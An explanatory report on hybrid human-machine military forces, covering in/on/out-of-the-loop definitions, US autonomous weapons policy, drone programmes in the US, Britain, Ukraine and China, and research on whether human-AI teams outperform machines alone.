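# Hybrid human-machine forces: automating militaries in steps, and the risks each form of human control leaves open

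## What is a hybrid force, and what do in, on and out of the loop mean?

A hybrid force is a military unit or service in which people and machines share the fighting tasks. A force becomes hybrid when machines take over jobs that soldiers used to do in person, such as scouting a road or destroying a vehicle, and commanders plan the unit around that division of labour. Some of the machines are remotely operated, such as a small attack drone that a pilot steers by video from a cellar a few kilometres away. Others are autonomous to some degree, meaning software does part of the work with nobody steering. The US Air Force, for example, is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly beside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots.

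Officials often reassure the public that such forces will always have a "human in the loop". The loop is a decision process in which information comes in, a person or machine decides, an action follows, and its result feeds the next decision. The phrase comes from engineering. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds it in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. People now use it alongside "on the loop" and "out of the loop" to describe how much say a person has in a machine's attack.

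### One attack, three designs

American doctrine divides an attack on an unplanned target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These can be put more plainly as five: find, identify, decide, fire and assess. A drone searching a stretch of road for a mobile rocket launcher, for example, finds something when its camera picks out a vehicle-sized shape. Identifying the shape means establishing that it is a launcher, not a lorry loaded with pipes, and that it belongs to the enemy. The decision is whether the launcher is worth attacking now, given anyone standing next to it. Firing covers the weapon's release and flight, and assessing means checking afterwards what it hit. An engagement is one use of a weapon against a target, however many of these steps a machine performs.

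The designs differ in how much control a person has over each attack. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person approves the specific target or attack. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no person able to intervene in time.

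| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine may propose; a person confirms | Machine; a person may see the result | Machine |
| Decide | Person approves this target | Machine, unless a person objects | Machine, within limits people set beforehand |
| Fire | Only after approval | Machine; a person can still call it off | Machine; nobody can call it off in time |
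| Assess | Person, often through the machine's sensors | Person, who can halt further attacks | Person, later, if at all |

A machine can therefore do much of the work while a person stays in the loop. Software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not fire is called a decision-support system, and a force may leave the first two steps almost entirely to it.

If the person in the loop falls asleep, the machine attacks nothing, whereas a machine with a sleeping person on the loop attacks whatever its software selects. Whether someone is on or out of the loop depends on whether they have time to stop an attack. Human Rights Watch, whose 2012 definitions of the three designs are still in use, argued at the time that weapons under very limited supervision should count as out of the loop. A supervised drone's operator can also go from on the loop to out of it during a flight, with no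 change to the software, if the radio link drops and the drone is programmed to keep selecting targets.

### How the Pentagon sorts weapons

In 2012, the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update. The 2023 policy bases its definitions on who selects the target and does not refer to the loop.

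The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is still autonomous by this definition, but it is designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

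*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" and "on the loop" to "operator-supervised." "Out of the loop" then covers autonomous weapons that are not operator-supervised.

The semi-autonomous category is broader than its name suggests. A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. A self-guiding missile qualifies because a person chose its target.

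Some missiles lock on to their target only after launch, and for these the department relies on procedure. The crew must fire so that, when the missile's seeker switches on, the only objects in its view are very probably the selected targets. Whether the weapon counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on the crew's training. If the crew fired the same missile towards a patch of sky with no particular aircraft in mind, then by the logic of the definition the missile would be selecting its own target.

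The boundary of a "specific target group" is also unclear. The department gives a particular flight of aircraft or a particular formation of tanks as examples, and rules out a general class, such as every tank of a given model. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The definition does not settle whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, since an operator selected the group but it no longer exists in the form the operator saw.

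### Which decision is the loop?

The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991, is the standard example of how ambiguous the loop labels can be. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) describes how it is used. The pilot's radar picks up an aircraft, which appears as a "track". The pilot establishes by various means that the track is hostile, then releases the missile. After that, the missile operates autonomously. It flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and works out the best path to an intercept.

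For the same missile, the pilot is in the loop if the loop means the decision to shoot at that aircraft, but out of it if the loop means the steering in the last part of the flight.

Experts disagree widely about when a person counts as in the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, compares two views. James Baker, who wrote *The Centaur's Dilemma*, holds that a person is always in the loop, because a person wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. Under Baker's definition, no weapon could ever be out of the loop, so the term would not distinguish one weapon from another. A British defence training card, *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean*, adds over, beside and after the loop to the usual three terms, and warns that none of the six means much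 until somebody specifies which loop is meant.

Much of the confusion goes away if "the loop" always refers to the decision to attack a particular target. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM is then in the loop, and the missile's homing is terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. The Pentagon makes the same distinction.

Even so, a weapon's label can change, because many weapons have more than one mode. C-RAM, a US Army gun that fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at incoming rockets, shells and mortar bombs, can run with a person in, on or out of the loop, as its operators prefer. The same is broadly true of the naval Phalanx gun it derives from, and of the Patriot air-defence missile, whose batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. In one mode the crew must approve a shot, and in another the system fires unless the crew prevents it. Crews have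 good reason to want the choice, because they have time to check a single unidentified aircraft before firing but not a salvo of incoming missiles.

Sometimes policy and habit, more than engineering, keep a human in the loop. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator still had to make the final decision on each target, which put the operator in the loop. Nobody can tell which arrangement is in use by looking at an Altius, and a change of orders could be enough to switch it.

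### Control over an attack, and the share of work done by machines

The terms in, on and out of the loop describe human control over a single engagement. The share of a whole force's work that machines do is a separate measure, and public debate often confuses the two.

The war in Ukraine shows that machines can carry out most strikes while people stay firmly in the loop, deciding whether to attack. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. The paper also describes the crew for a typical strike. Each drone has its own pilot, another person monitors the sensors and signs of jamming, an engineer prepares the explosive charge, and a commander decides whether to attack. A strike by one small drone on one target may involve three to six people.

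Conversely, an air force could already rely almost entirely on pilots and mechanics in the 1990s and still own a weapon that picked its own targets. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar emitters and destroys the ones it detects. According to Just Security, it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

The percentage of an army's strikes that are uncrewed doesn't show who chooses the targets. Suppose two forces each carry out 100 strikes. The first uses drones for 80 of them, and an officer approves every strike. The second uses crewed aircraft for 98 and radar-hunting drones that choose their own targets for the other two. Machines fly 80 percent of the first force's strikes and only 2 percent of the second's, but the second is the only force that carries out strikes in which no person approved the target, and these make up 2 percent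 of its total.

Storey (2025) proposes four stages by which a force moves along the scale of tasks. Storey is a US Army major who worked on integrating new equipment into formations, and his article carries a notice that it does not represent the Army's official view.

In the first stage, reinforcement, a machine does something better than a human body can, and the crew does the rest. A cannon, for example, throws a charge further than an arm can. In substitution, the machine goes into danger in the soldier's place. Storey's examples are the bomb-disposal robot and the first-person-view drone, which a trained operator flies at an armoured vehicle using a camera in its nose. Augmentation begins when people direct machines without continuously steering them, a threshold Storey places at drones that follow set waypoints. Replacement, which he treats as hypothetical, removes people from the hazard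 completely and gives the machines a goal to reach within the laws of armed conflict. He worries that an enemy would find loopholes in rules that inflexible machines cannot get around without human help.

The sequence is useful, but it covers two different changes. The steps up to and including substitution move soldiers out of range of the guns. From augmentation onwards, judgment also starts to move from people to machines. Even after an army has completed substitution and has hardly anyone left at the front, a person still aims every weapon. Storey says augmentation is presently limited by the insistence on a human in the loop, which he explains as appropriate human judgment before an attack. But having a human in the loop and exercising appropriate human judgment are different standards, and American policy for weapons in general has adopted only the second.

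### Is the loop worth keeping?

The main complaint about the loop terms is that they indicate only whether a person is present. DiNapoli writes that a person counts as in or on the loop whether awake or asleep at the switch. He borrows an example from Article 36, a British campaign group, of an operator who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else about the target. Such an operator is in the loop by any definition. C-RAM comes uncomfortably close to this. A former operator whom DiNapoli quotes described pressing a button that authorises the gun to track and destroy whatever is coming in, and said that this sort of involvement approaches the limits of what people can react to in so short a time.

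The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, on whom DiNapoli also draws, count nine different roles that the label "human in the loop" can cover. These include correcting the machine's errors, slowing the process down, and being a "warm body" whose presence merely preserves a job.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar charge about AI decision systems in general. They recommend asking what the person can see, when the person can step in, and whether stepping in changes anything. They also cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses occurring where the AI alone outperformed the person. That evidence does not come from battlefields, but it counts against the assumption that adding a person necessarily improves a decision.

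Another objection is that thinking in terms of the loop focuses attention on the last person to touch the controls and away from everyone who designed them. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. No weapon was involved, but a crew at a weapon console depends just as much on what its designers chose to show.

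Supporters of these terms think they make regulation possible. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US command that defends North America, used them that way before the Senate in 2020, when he said he wanted to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for speed, and to mark out the key decisions that people must still make. Supporters have a point. A tester can establish whether a weapon will fire without approval. It is much harder to establish whether the operator understood what the screen was showing, and a rule that nobody can check is not obviously better than a crude one. Critics also tend to keep the same positions under other names. In DiNapoli's replacement scheme, people exercise control as designers and testers, as operators, and as supervisors, and he concedes that the last two are roughly in and on the loop. The terms are adequate for recording a person's position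 in the process, but they mislead when officials offer them as a guarantee about the decision.

Providence complains that some defence officials assure audiences that a human in the loop is Pentagon policy, when it has never been so except for nuclear weapons. That claim needs updating because the phrase entered targeting doctrine in 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revised doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April describes current practice as "human in the loop", but also describes expected future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor.

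Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the 2023 directive, put the commitment differently: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." This is a weaker promise than keeping a human in the loop, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody is watching. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, quotes her and reads the statement as the stronger promise.

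### Two standards for the quality of control

Two other phrases are meant to cover what the loop terms leave out. The American one is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense requires its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow such judgment, but it does not define the phrase. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise the judgment hours earlier, when deciding where to release a weapon, for how long and against what.

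Many states and campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control". Broadly, it means that a person has enough understanding, time and power to direct or prevent an attack. The term goes back to a paper that Article 36 wrote for a 2014 meeting of experts, and states have never agreed on a definition.

DiNapoli compares four proposals. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control asks the most of the individual, who must be fully aware of the target area, think actively about the attack with time to deliberate, and have a means of calling it off quickly. Article 36 calls for predictable technology, accurate information, a chance to intervene in time, and accountability. The International Committee of the Red Cross adds limits on targets, places and duration. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asks for informed decisions, enough information to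 judge whether the attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. Its proposal is the only one that leaves out the power to intervene once an attack is under way.

DiNapoli would also leave it out. He thinks control is generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape what the system does, and much of that shaping can happen in design and testing. He applies this to C-RAM in its fully autonomous mode. Software engineers studied the data and wrote the rules that separate a mortar bomb from a harmless object. He counts this as human control because the gun fires according to judgments they made in advance about a class of targets, even though nobody approves the shot. The same gun fails the robot arms committee's test almost by definition, because that test requires judgment about the particular target by someone who can still change the outcome, and nobody has time to deliberate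 about the object in the sky.

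## Which militaries are mixing people and machines, and in what proportions?

The United States publishes the most detail about its hybrid force, though much of it is still only planned. Ukraine uses a hybrid force every day. Britain has adopted a ratio for its army, and China parades its machines but publishes little about how many it has or who would control them. The percentages officials quote are hard to compare because some are shares of aircraft, some of people and some of damage to the enemy.

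### The US Air Force's uncrewed wingmen

Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCAs, are drones that will carry extra sensors and missiles for the crewed fighters beside them and take some of the risks pilots would otherwise face. The Air Force has long wanted about 1,000 of them. That number is based on a March 2023 assumption by Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, of two drones for each of 300 F-35s and each of 200 fighters of a future type (Rosenberg, 2024, *AFA 2024*). By 2024, planners were considering more drones per fighter.

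In June 2026 the Air Force awarded the programme's first production contracts, to General Atomics for the FQ-42A and to Anduril for the FQ-44A. The two aircraft make up the first batch, Increment 1. The service expects to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, but it would not disclose the contracts' value or how many of each aircraft it ordered, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). Anduril's Ohio factory finished its first FQ-44A in July. In September Troy Meink, the current Air Force secretary, set a target of 500 by 2032. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) describes this as a step up from the service's recent plans.

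If the Air Force had only 150 CCAs at the end of 2030, it would need another 175 a year to reach 500 two years later. Anduril alone aims to build 150 a year, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes*, so the limit may be money rather than factories. The same report puts the price at about $20 million per aircraft before mission equipment, so 500 would cost about $10 billion. The 2027 budget includes the first request to Congress for money to buy CCAs, $996.5 million, and the House's defence policy bill would cut nearly $137 million from the programme's research.

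The Air Force had 1,098 crewed fighters in May 2026, according to a notice Meink sent to Congress that is cited in Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure*. If that fleet stayed the same size, 500 CCAs would make up 31 percent of the combined total, and 1,000 would make up 48 percent. But the Air Force says it needs 1,509 crewed fighters by 2035, a figure that is counted on a somewhat different basis and excludes the drones. With 1,509 fighters, 500 drones would be a quarter of the total. So for now, the service is planning to add drones alongside its pilots. Air Force general David Tabor said in October that the drones could reduce the fighter requirement in later versions of the plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Air Force just starting CCA drone sustainment planning*.

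Meink also wants 500 of a cheaper, propeller-class successor to the MQ-9 Reaper, the remotely piloted drone that the Air Force has used for reconnaissance and strikes for almost two decades. MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* lists strike, surveillance, jamming and relaying radio traffic among the successor's possible jobs. The Reaper fleet is down to 135 after at least 45 were lost in the Middle East. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in May that Reapers had carried out far more strikes against Iran than any other aircraft. So uncrewed aircraft already do a great deal of American bombing, but a pilot flies each one remotely.

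The Navy has started with a carrier-based refuelling drone, the MQ-25 Stingray. It plans a total of 76, including three in its 2027 request (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Navy officials call the MQ-25 a "pathfinder" for a future air wing in which drones could fly various missions.

### Who fires a CCA's missile?

The U.S. Air Force claims to keep a human in the loop for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). Its announcement of the first live firing, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, says that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, says the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

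These statements are consistent if the pilot picks out one hostile aircraft and the software then works out the range, angle and moment to fire. They conflict if the pilot's parameters can be just an area of sky and a type of aircraft, because the software then chooses the target. The announcement does not give the parameters.

There is little outside evidence to settle it. In that first test, an FQ-44A prototype fired an AIM-120 AMRAAM missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reports that General Atomics' aircraft had launched the same missile from its internal bay by December. The firings are good evidence that the aircraft can launch a missile, but they don't show how a pilot in a dogfight would approve shots for several drones at once, or what happens to the promise of command "at all times" when an enemy jams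 the radio.

The Air Force hasn't settled on the software either. It buys software separately from the aircraft, and in June it admitted six companies to a pool from which it can license software for six years. It plans to choose a main supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* presents separate buying as a way to move programs between airframes and update them quickly. It also means the way a pilot approves a shot could change after the aircraft enter service. Lawmakers have asked for detailed briefings on the link between pilot and machine, according to Military Times (2026).

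### Project Agincourt and its money

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer and established by 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will prepare for it. Owen West, who runs the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the project.

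Hegseth wants a "high-low mix" of expensive weapons and large numbers of cheap autonomous ones, but the published accounts of his speech and memo give no ratio. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter in which West and Strasiser instead say that competitions, exercises and combat will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in bulk and which it drops.

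The new command may not get everything Hegseth described. The president can create a command on his own authority, according to National Law Review, but its commander would need Senate confirmation, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. In June, before Hegseth's announcement, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defence policy bill that would authorise a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. It would have its own budget line and career paths, but weaker powers to buy equipment than Hegseth wants. The House bill has no such provision, so it could still be dropped when the two chambers negotiate.

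The funding is similarly uncertain. The administration has requested but not yet received $53.6 billion to expand drone production in 2027. It put the request in a separate $350 billion package that it hopes to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority. House appropriators called that approach "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate's regular spending bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, roughly a ninth of the drone request. In September Congress extended the previous year's funding, largely unchanged, until 11 December.

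### The Army's autonomous companies

A day after Hegseth's speech, the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the Army to prioritize buying and fielding several kinds of autonomous systems by fiscal 2028. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) lists artillery and missiles, combat vehicles, supply boats, machines that clear minefields and other obstacles, reconnaissance systems, and drones and robots that accompany crewed vehicles and aircraft. Telle also told planners to fit such machines into at least six existing types of unit, and to add drone and robotics specialists to every unit that could use them.

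The Army then assigned experiments to its large formations, which MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) sets out:

| Formation | What it will test |
|---|---|
| I Corps | An autonomous artillery battery and an autonomous watercraft company |
| III Corps | An autonomous armoured reconnaissance company |
| V Corps | An autonomous company for breaching obstacles |
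| XVIII Airborne Corps | Autonomous companies for aerial surveillance and for air transport |
| Eighth Army | Attack helicopters working with uncrewed aircraft |

These units are still to be tested, and nobody has published how many soldiers or machines each would have. The word "autonomous" also doesn't specify what people would do. An autonomous artillery battery might consist of driverless launchers whose crew approves every shot from a few kilometres back, or of launchers that find and attack targets without human approval. Roles are clearest in the Eighth Army project, where helicopter pilots will directly control the drones' sensors and use them to find targets beyond the horizon. Telle's order and Hegseth's memo, as Military Times describes them, deal with organisation, purchasing and staff, and set no new rule on who must approve an attack. The Pentagon's general policy on autonomous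 weapons still applies.

An earlier, more modest and specific plan came from the Army office for new technology, which in 2025 intended to field a first human-machine platoon in fiscal 2027. In Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*, an officer from that office said machines should make first contact with the enemy instead of soldiers.

### Britain's 20-40-40

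Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended a "20-40-40" mix for the Army. Crewed platforms such as tanks and helicopters would make up 20%. Another 40% would be reusable uncrewed systems, such as drones that commanders hope to get back but can accept losing. The remaining 40% would be consumables, meaning single-use weapons such as shells, rockets, missiles and one-way attack drones.

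General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, has explained the percentages as shares of lethality, meaning how much of the damage to the enemy each layer should cause. On that reading, if the Army destroyed 100 enemy vehicles, crewed platforms would account for about 20, reusable drones for 40, and single-use weapons for the other 40. The percentages do not count soldiers, so they do not imply an army that is one-fifth human. They can't sensibly count objects either, because a single artillery regiment could fire thousands of shells in a week, which would outnumber everything in the other categories.

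The ratio is therefore a poor measure of autonomy. A conventional shell counts towards the last 40 even when soldiers load and aim the gun, and an army could meet all three targets whether people approved every attack or almost none. The ratio is also a goal, and Britain has not published figures on how close the Army is to it. Under the review, autonomy is meant to complement the "heavy metal" of tanks and artillery, as Airforce Technology's *Comand AI embed in the UK defence ahead of DSEI 2025* (2025) notes. Since 2022, British policy has promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a looser commitment than keeping a human in the loop.

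The British Army had already tried the idea in 2018, in an exercise announced in the UK government's *British Army set to redefine warfare with joint Autonomous Warrior* (2018). The exercise tested surveillance and the use of uncrewed ground and air vehicles for the "last mile" of resupply, the dangerous final stretch to troops in combat.

### Ukraine

Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the military in 2024. Robert Brovdi, its commander since 2025, has said that it has about 2 percent of the country's military personnel and accounts for around a third of the targets that Ukrainian forces hit. Ukrainian drone units film their strikes and earn points towards new equipment for confirmed hits, so the claim rests on more than a commander's word about his own troops, but the points also give units a reason to claim as many hits as they can.

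The 2 percent figure also leaves out most Ukrainian drone operators, who serve in ordinary brigades, and it measures something different from CSIS's 80 percent figure, which covers strike missions by both sides.

Ground robots came later, and most of them carry ammunition and food forward and bring wounded soldiers back, along roads that enemy drones watch constantly. Some carry machine guns or explosives. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only robots and drones, and in July 2025 another brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. In both cases people steered the robots from a distance. A ground robot can also need more people than a small drone. It gets stuck in mud and craters, so besides a remote driver it often needs someone flying a drone overhead to show the way, as well as mechanics and somebody to recover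 it if it breaks down.

For strikes, the best available estimate of the ratio of people to machines is CSIS's count of three to six people per small drone. Those crews normally keep a person in the loop, though some drones guide themselves on the final approach when jamming cuts the radio link.

### China

Pictures and doctrine indicate that China is combining people and machines, but there are no reliable figures for the proportions. At its parade in September 2025, the People's Liberation Army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, armed ground robots and uncrewed vessels. That November, the air force released footage of a GJ-11 stealth attack drone flying in formation with a J-20 fighter and a J-16D jamming aircraft. China has also built a two-seat version of the J-20, and Chinese state media have suggested that the second crew member could direct drones.

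None of this shows that Chinese units can fight this way. Aircraft can fly side by side for a camera without exchanging any data, and a parade shows only that the vehicles exist. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Georgetown University researcher Sam Bresnick, draws on dozens of Chinese-language articles by defence specialists. Many of these specialists doubted that their own military had the data, networks and testing to make such systems dependable. The articles predate the 2025 displays, and writers who want more funding have an incentive to stress the gaps, but the articles are still better evidence about working units than a flypast is.

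China officially says that weapon systems should remain under human control, a position it set out in a 2021 paper on military AI submitted to the United Nations. It has not said which decisions a J-20 crew would make and which the drone would make for itself.

### How many people does an uncrewed aircraft need?

The Reaper is a good test of what "uncrewed" means because the Air Force has operated it for so long. Suppose a unit has to keep one Reaper over an area day and night. A week has 168 hours, and after leave, training and sickness one person covers about 34 of them, so each round-the-clock post needs five people. A pilot and a sensor operator fly the aircraft. The other staffing figures below are illustrative assumptions.

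| Job | Posts filled at one time | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot and sensor operator | 2, day and night | 10 |
| Intelligence coordinator | 1, day and night | 5 |
| Analysts watching the video | 4, day and night | 20 |
| Crew for take-off and landing | 2, part of the day | 4 |
| Aircraft mechanics | Varies | 40 |
| Technicians for control stations and links | Varies | 20 |
| **Total** | | **99** |

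The last line is based loosely on a real unit. DVIDS's *25th ACMS Shifts to 24/7 Combat Support* (2026) describes a squadron in Nevada whose roughly 120 people maintain the ground stations from which crews fly Reapers. If such a squadron supported six aircraft in the air at once, it would have about 20 technicians for each. The real squadron was so short of qualified people that its group commander let senior airmen do the final safety inspections of the cockpits, which are normally done by higher ranks.

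Suppose better software let the same two operators fly four Reapers instead of one. The ten people in the first row would become two and a half per aircraft, and the total would drop by 8 percent, from 99 to about 92. If software also took over most of the video analysis and cut the analysts from 20 to five, the unit would still need about 77 people per aircraft, because most of its members are mechanics and technicians.

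A CCA will need fewer people to fly it than a Reaper does, if the software works, and it won't circle over one place all day. It is still unclear how many people it will need on the ground. Lieutenant General Linda Hurry, who heads the Air Force's maintenance and supply command, said in October 2026 that her staff were "just starting" to work out how to support the aircraft. Her command already had about 8,200 unfilled posts.

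### What each force automated first

Most of these forces began using uncrewed machines for supply and scouting early. Britain tried out uncrewed resupply in 2018, the US Navy's first carrier drone is a tanker, and Ukraine's ground robots mostly haul loads. Ukraine's flying drones moved from scouting to striking during the war, but pilots still controlled them for most of the flight. The US Air Force's Increment 1, by contrast, is for air-to-air combat, one of the fastest kinds of fighting. The service is automating much of the flying and the firing sequence, but promises that a person will decide whether to shoot. The Army's list for 2028 is broader, with artillery and combat vehicles on the same timetable as supply boats.

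All four countries say people will keep some control over attacks, but their promises differ. The US Air Force has promised that a human will approve every weapon release by a CCA. Britain has promised human involvement that suits the circumstances, and China has promised human control in general terms. In Ukraine, the human role comes mainly from how crews work, since a pilot usually has to find the target and fly the drone most of the way to it. Ukrainian infantry still hold most of the front line, and all four forces depend on people to repair the machines.

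## Why automate in steps?

Most of the forces described above automated supply and scouting first and left the decision to attack to people. They did so partly because those tasks were the easiest to automate, but many officers and analysts also defend the order on principle. They think a force should hand over one task at a time, under tight limits, and go further only when the last step has worked. These gradualists disagree about how much a force should eventually automate, and some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

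### People and machines make different mistakes

The best-known argument is that people and machines fail in different ways, so each can cover for the other. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016) calls such a team a centaur, a chess term taken from the half-human, half-horse creature. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov started a form of chess in which players consult computers. The software catches blunders, while the person manages the strategy and decides which moves the computer should examine.

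Scharre divides the human role in an attack into three jobs: making the weapon work, judging whether the attack is right, and stopping it if something goes wrong. In April 1999 an American crew did all three over Serbia. They were using a missile's camera to steer it towards the reported position of a radar when the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With about three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field.

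Scharre argues that software can take over the steering and leave the other two jobs to people. C-RAM works this way when its crew has to approve each shot. Its software marks a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the operator checks that the incoming object is a rocket or mortar bomb. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker, because a fault in one engagement can't carry into the next unless someone presses the button again.

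The strongest objection to the centaur argument is in one of Scharre's own footnotes. He concedes that in fast chess, with 30 to 60 seconds per move, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors. He also expects computers to overtake human-machine teams at slower games as they improve. C-RAM operators often have only seconds. The argument is therefore strongest when a crew has time to check a target again, such as a parked vehicle, and weak against a salvo of rockets.

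For a human check to reduce errors, the person and the software must also make different mistakes. Suppose each mistakes one lorry in ten for a rocket launcher. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one lorry in a hundred, but if the same tarpaulins always mislead them both, the rate stays at one in ten.

Several sources can agree and still be wrong, even without AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts, his snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised his men to shoot. They fired on the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He wants such software to inform the decision, but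 a person to make it.

In *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) doubt that people will stay in charge of human-machine teams. They suspect that AI will direct groups of human soldiers in important kinds of fighting, the reverse of what Scharre has in mind. Even with a person approving every shot, AI could be in charge if software decides where each crew goes and which targets it sees.

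### Do teams do better than machines alone?

The largest tests of the centaur argument come from outside the military. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Wilson and colleagues cite this review to argue against adding people by default. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI.

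Each experiment in the review measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (measured as Hedges' g). But they scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two was better alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39 lower.

The losses came in tasks where participants chose between fixed options (−0.27), as a person does when approving a target. Tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but this is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

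The relative strength of the two partners mattered even more. The team beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better alone, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss had both outcomes. At sorting photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

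This is a problem for people who favor automating in steps, because it suggests that a human approver may help early on, when the software is worse than a trained crew, but do harm later, once the software is better.

Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each step. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is roughly what Scharre proposes, but that comparison can't show that dividing the task caused the better results.

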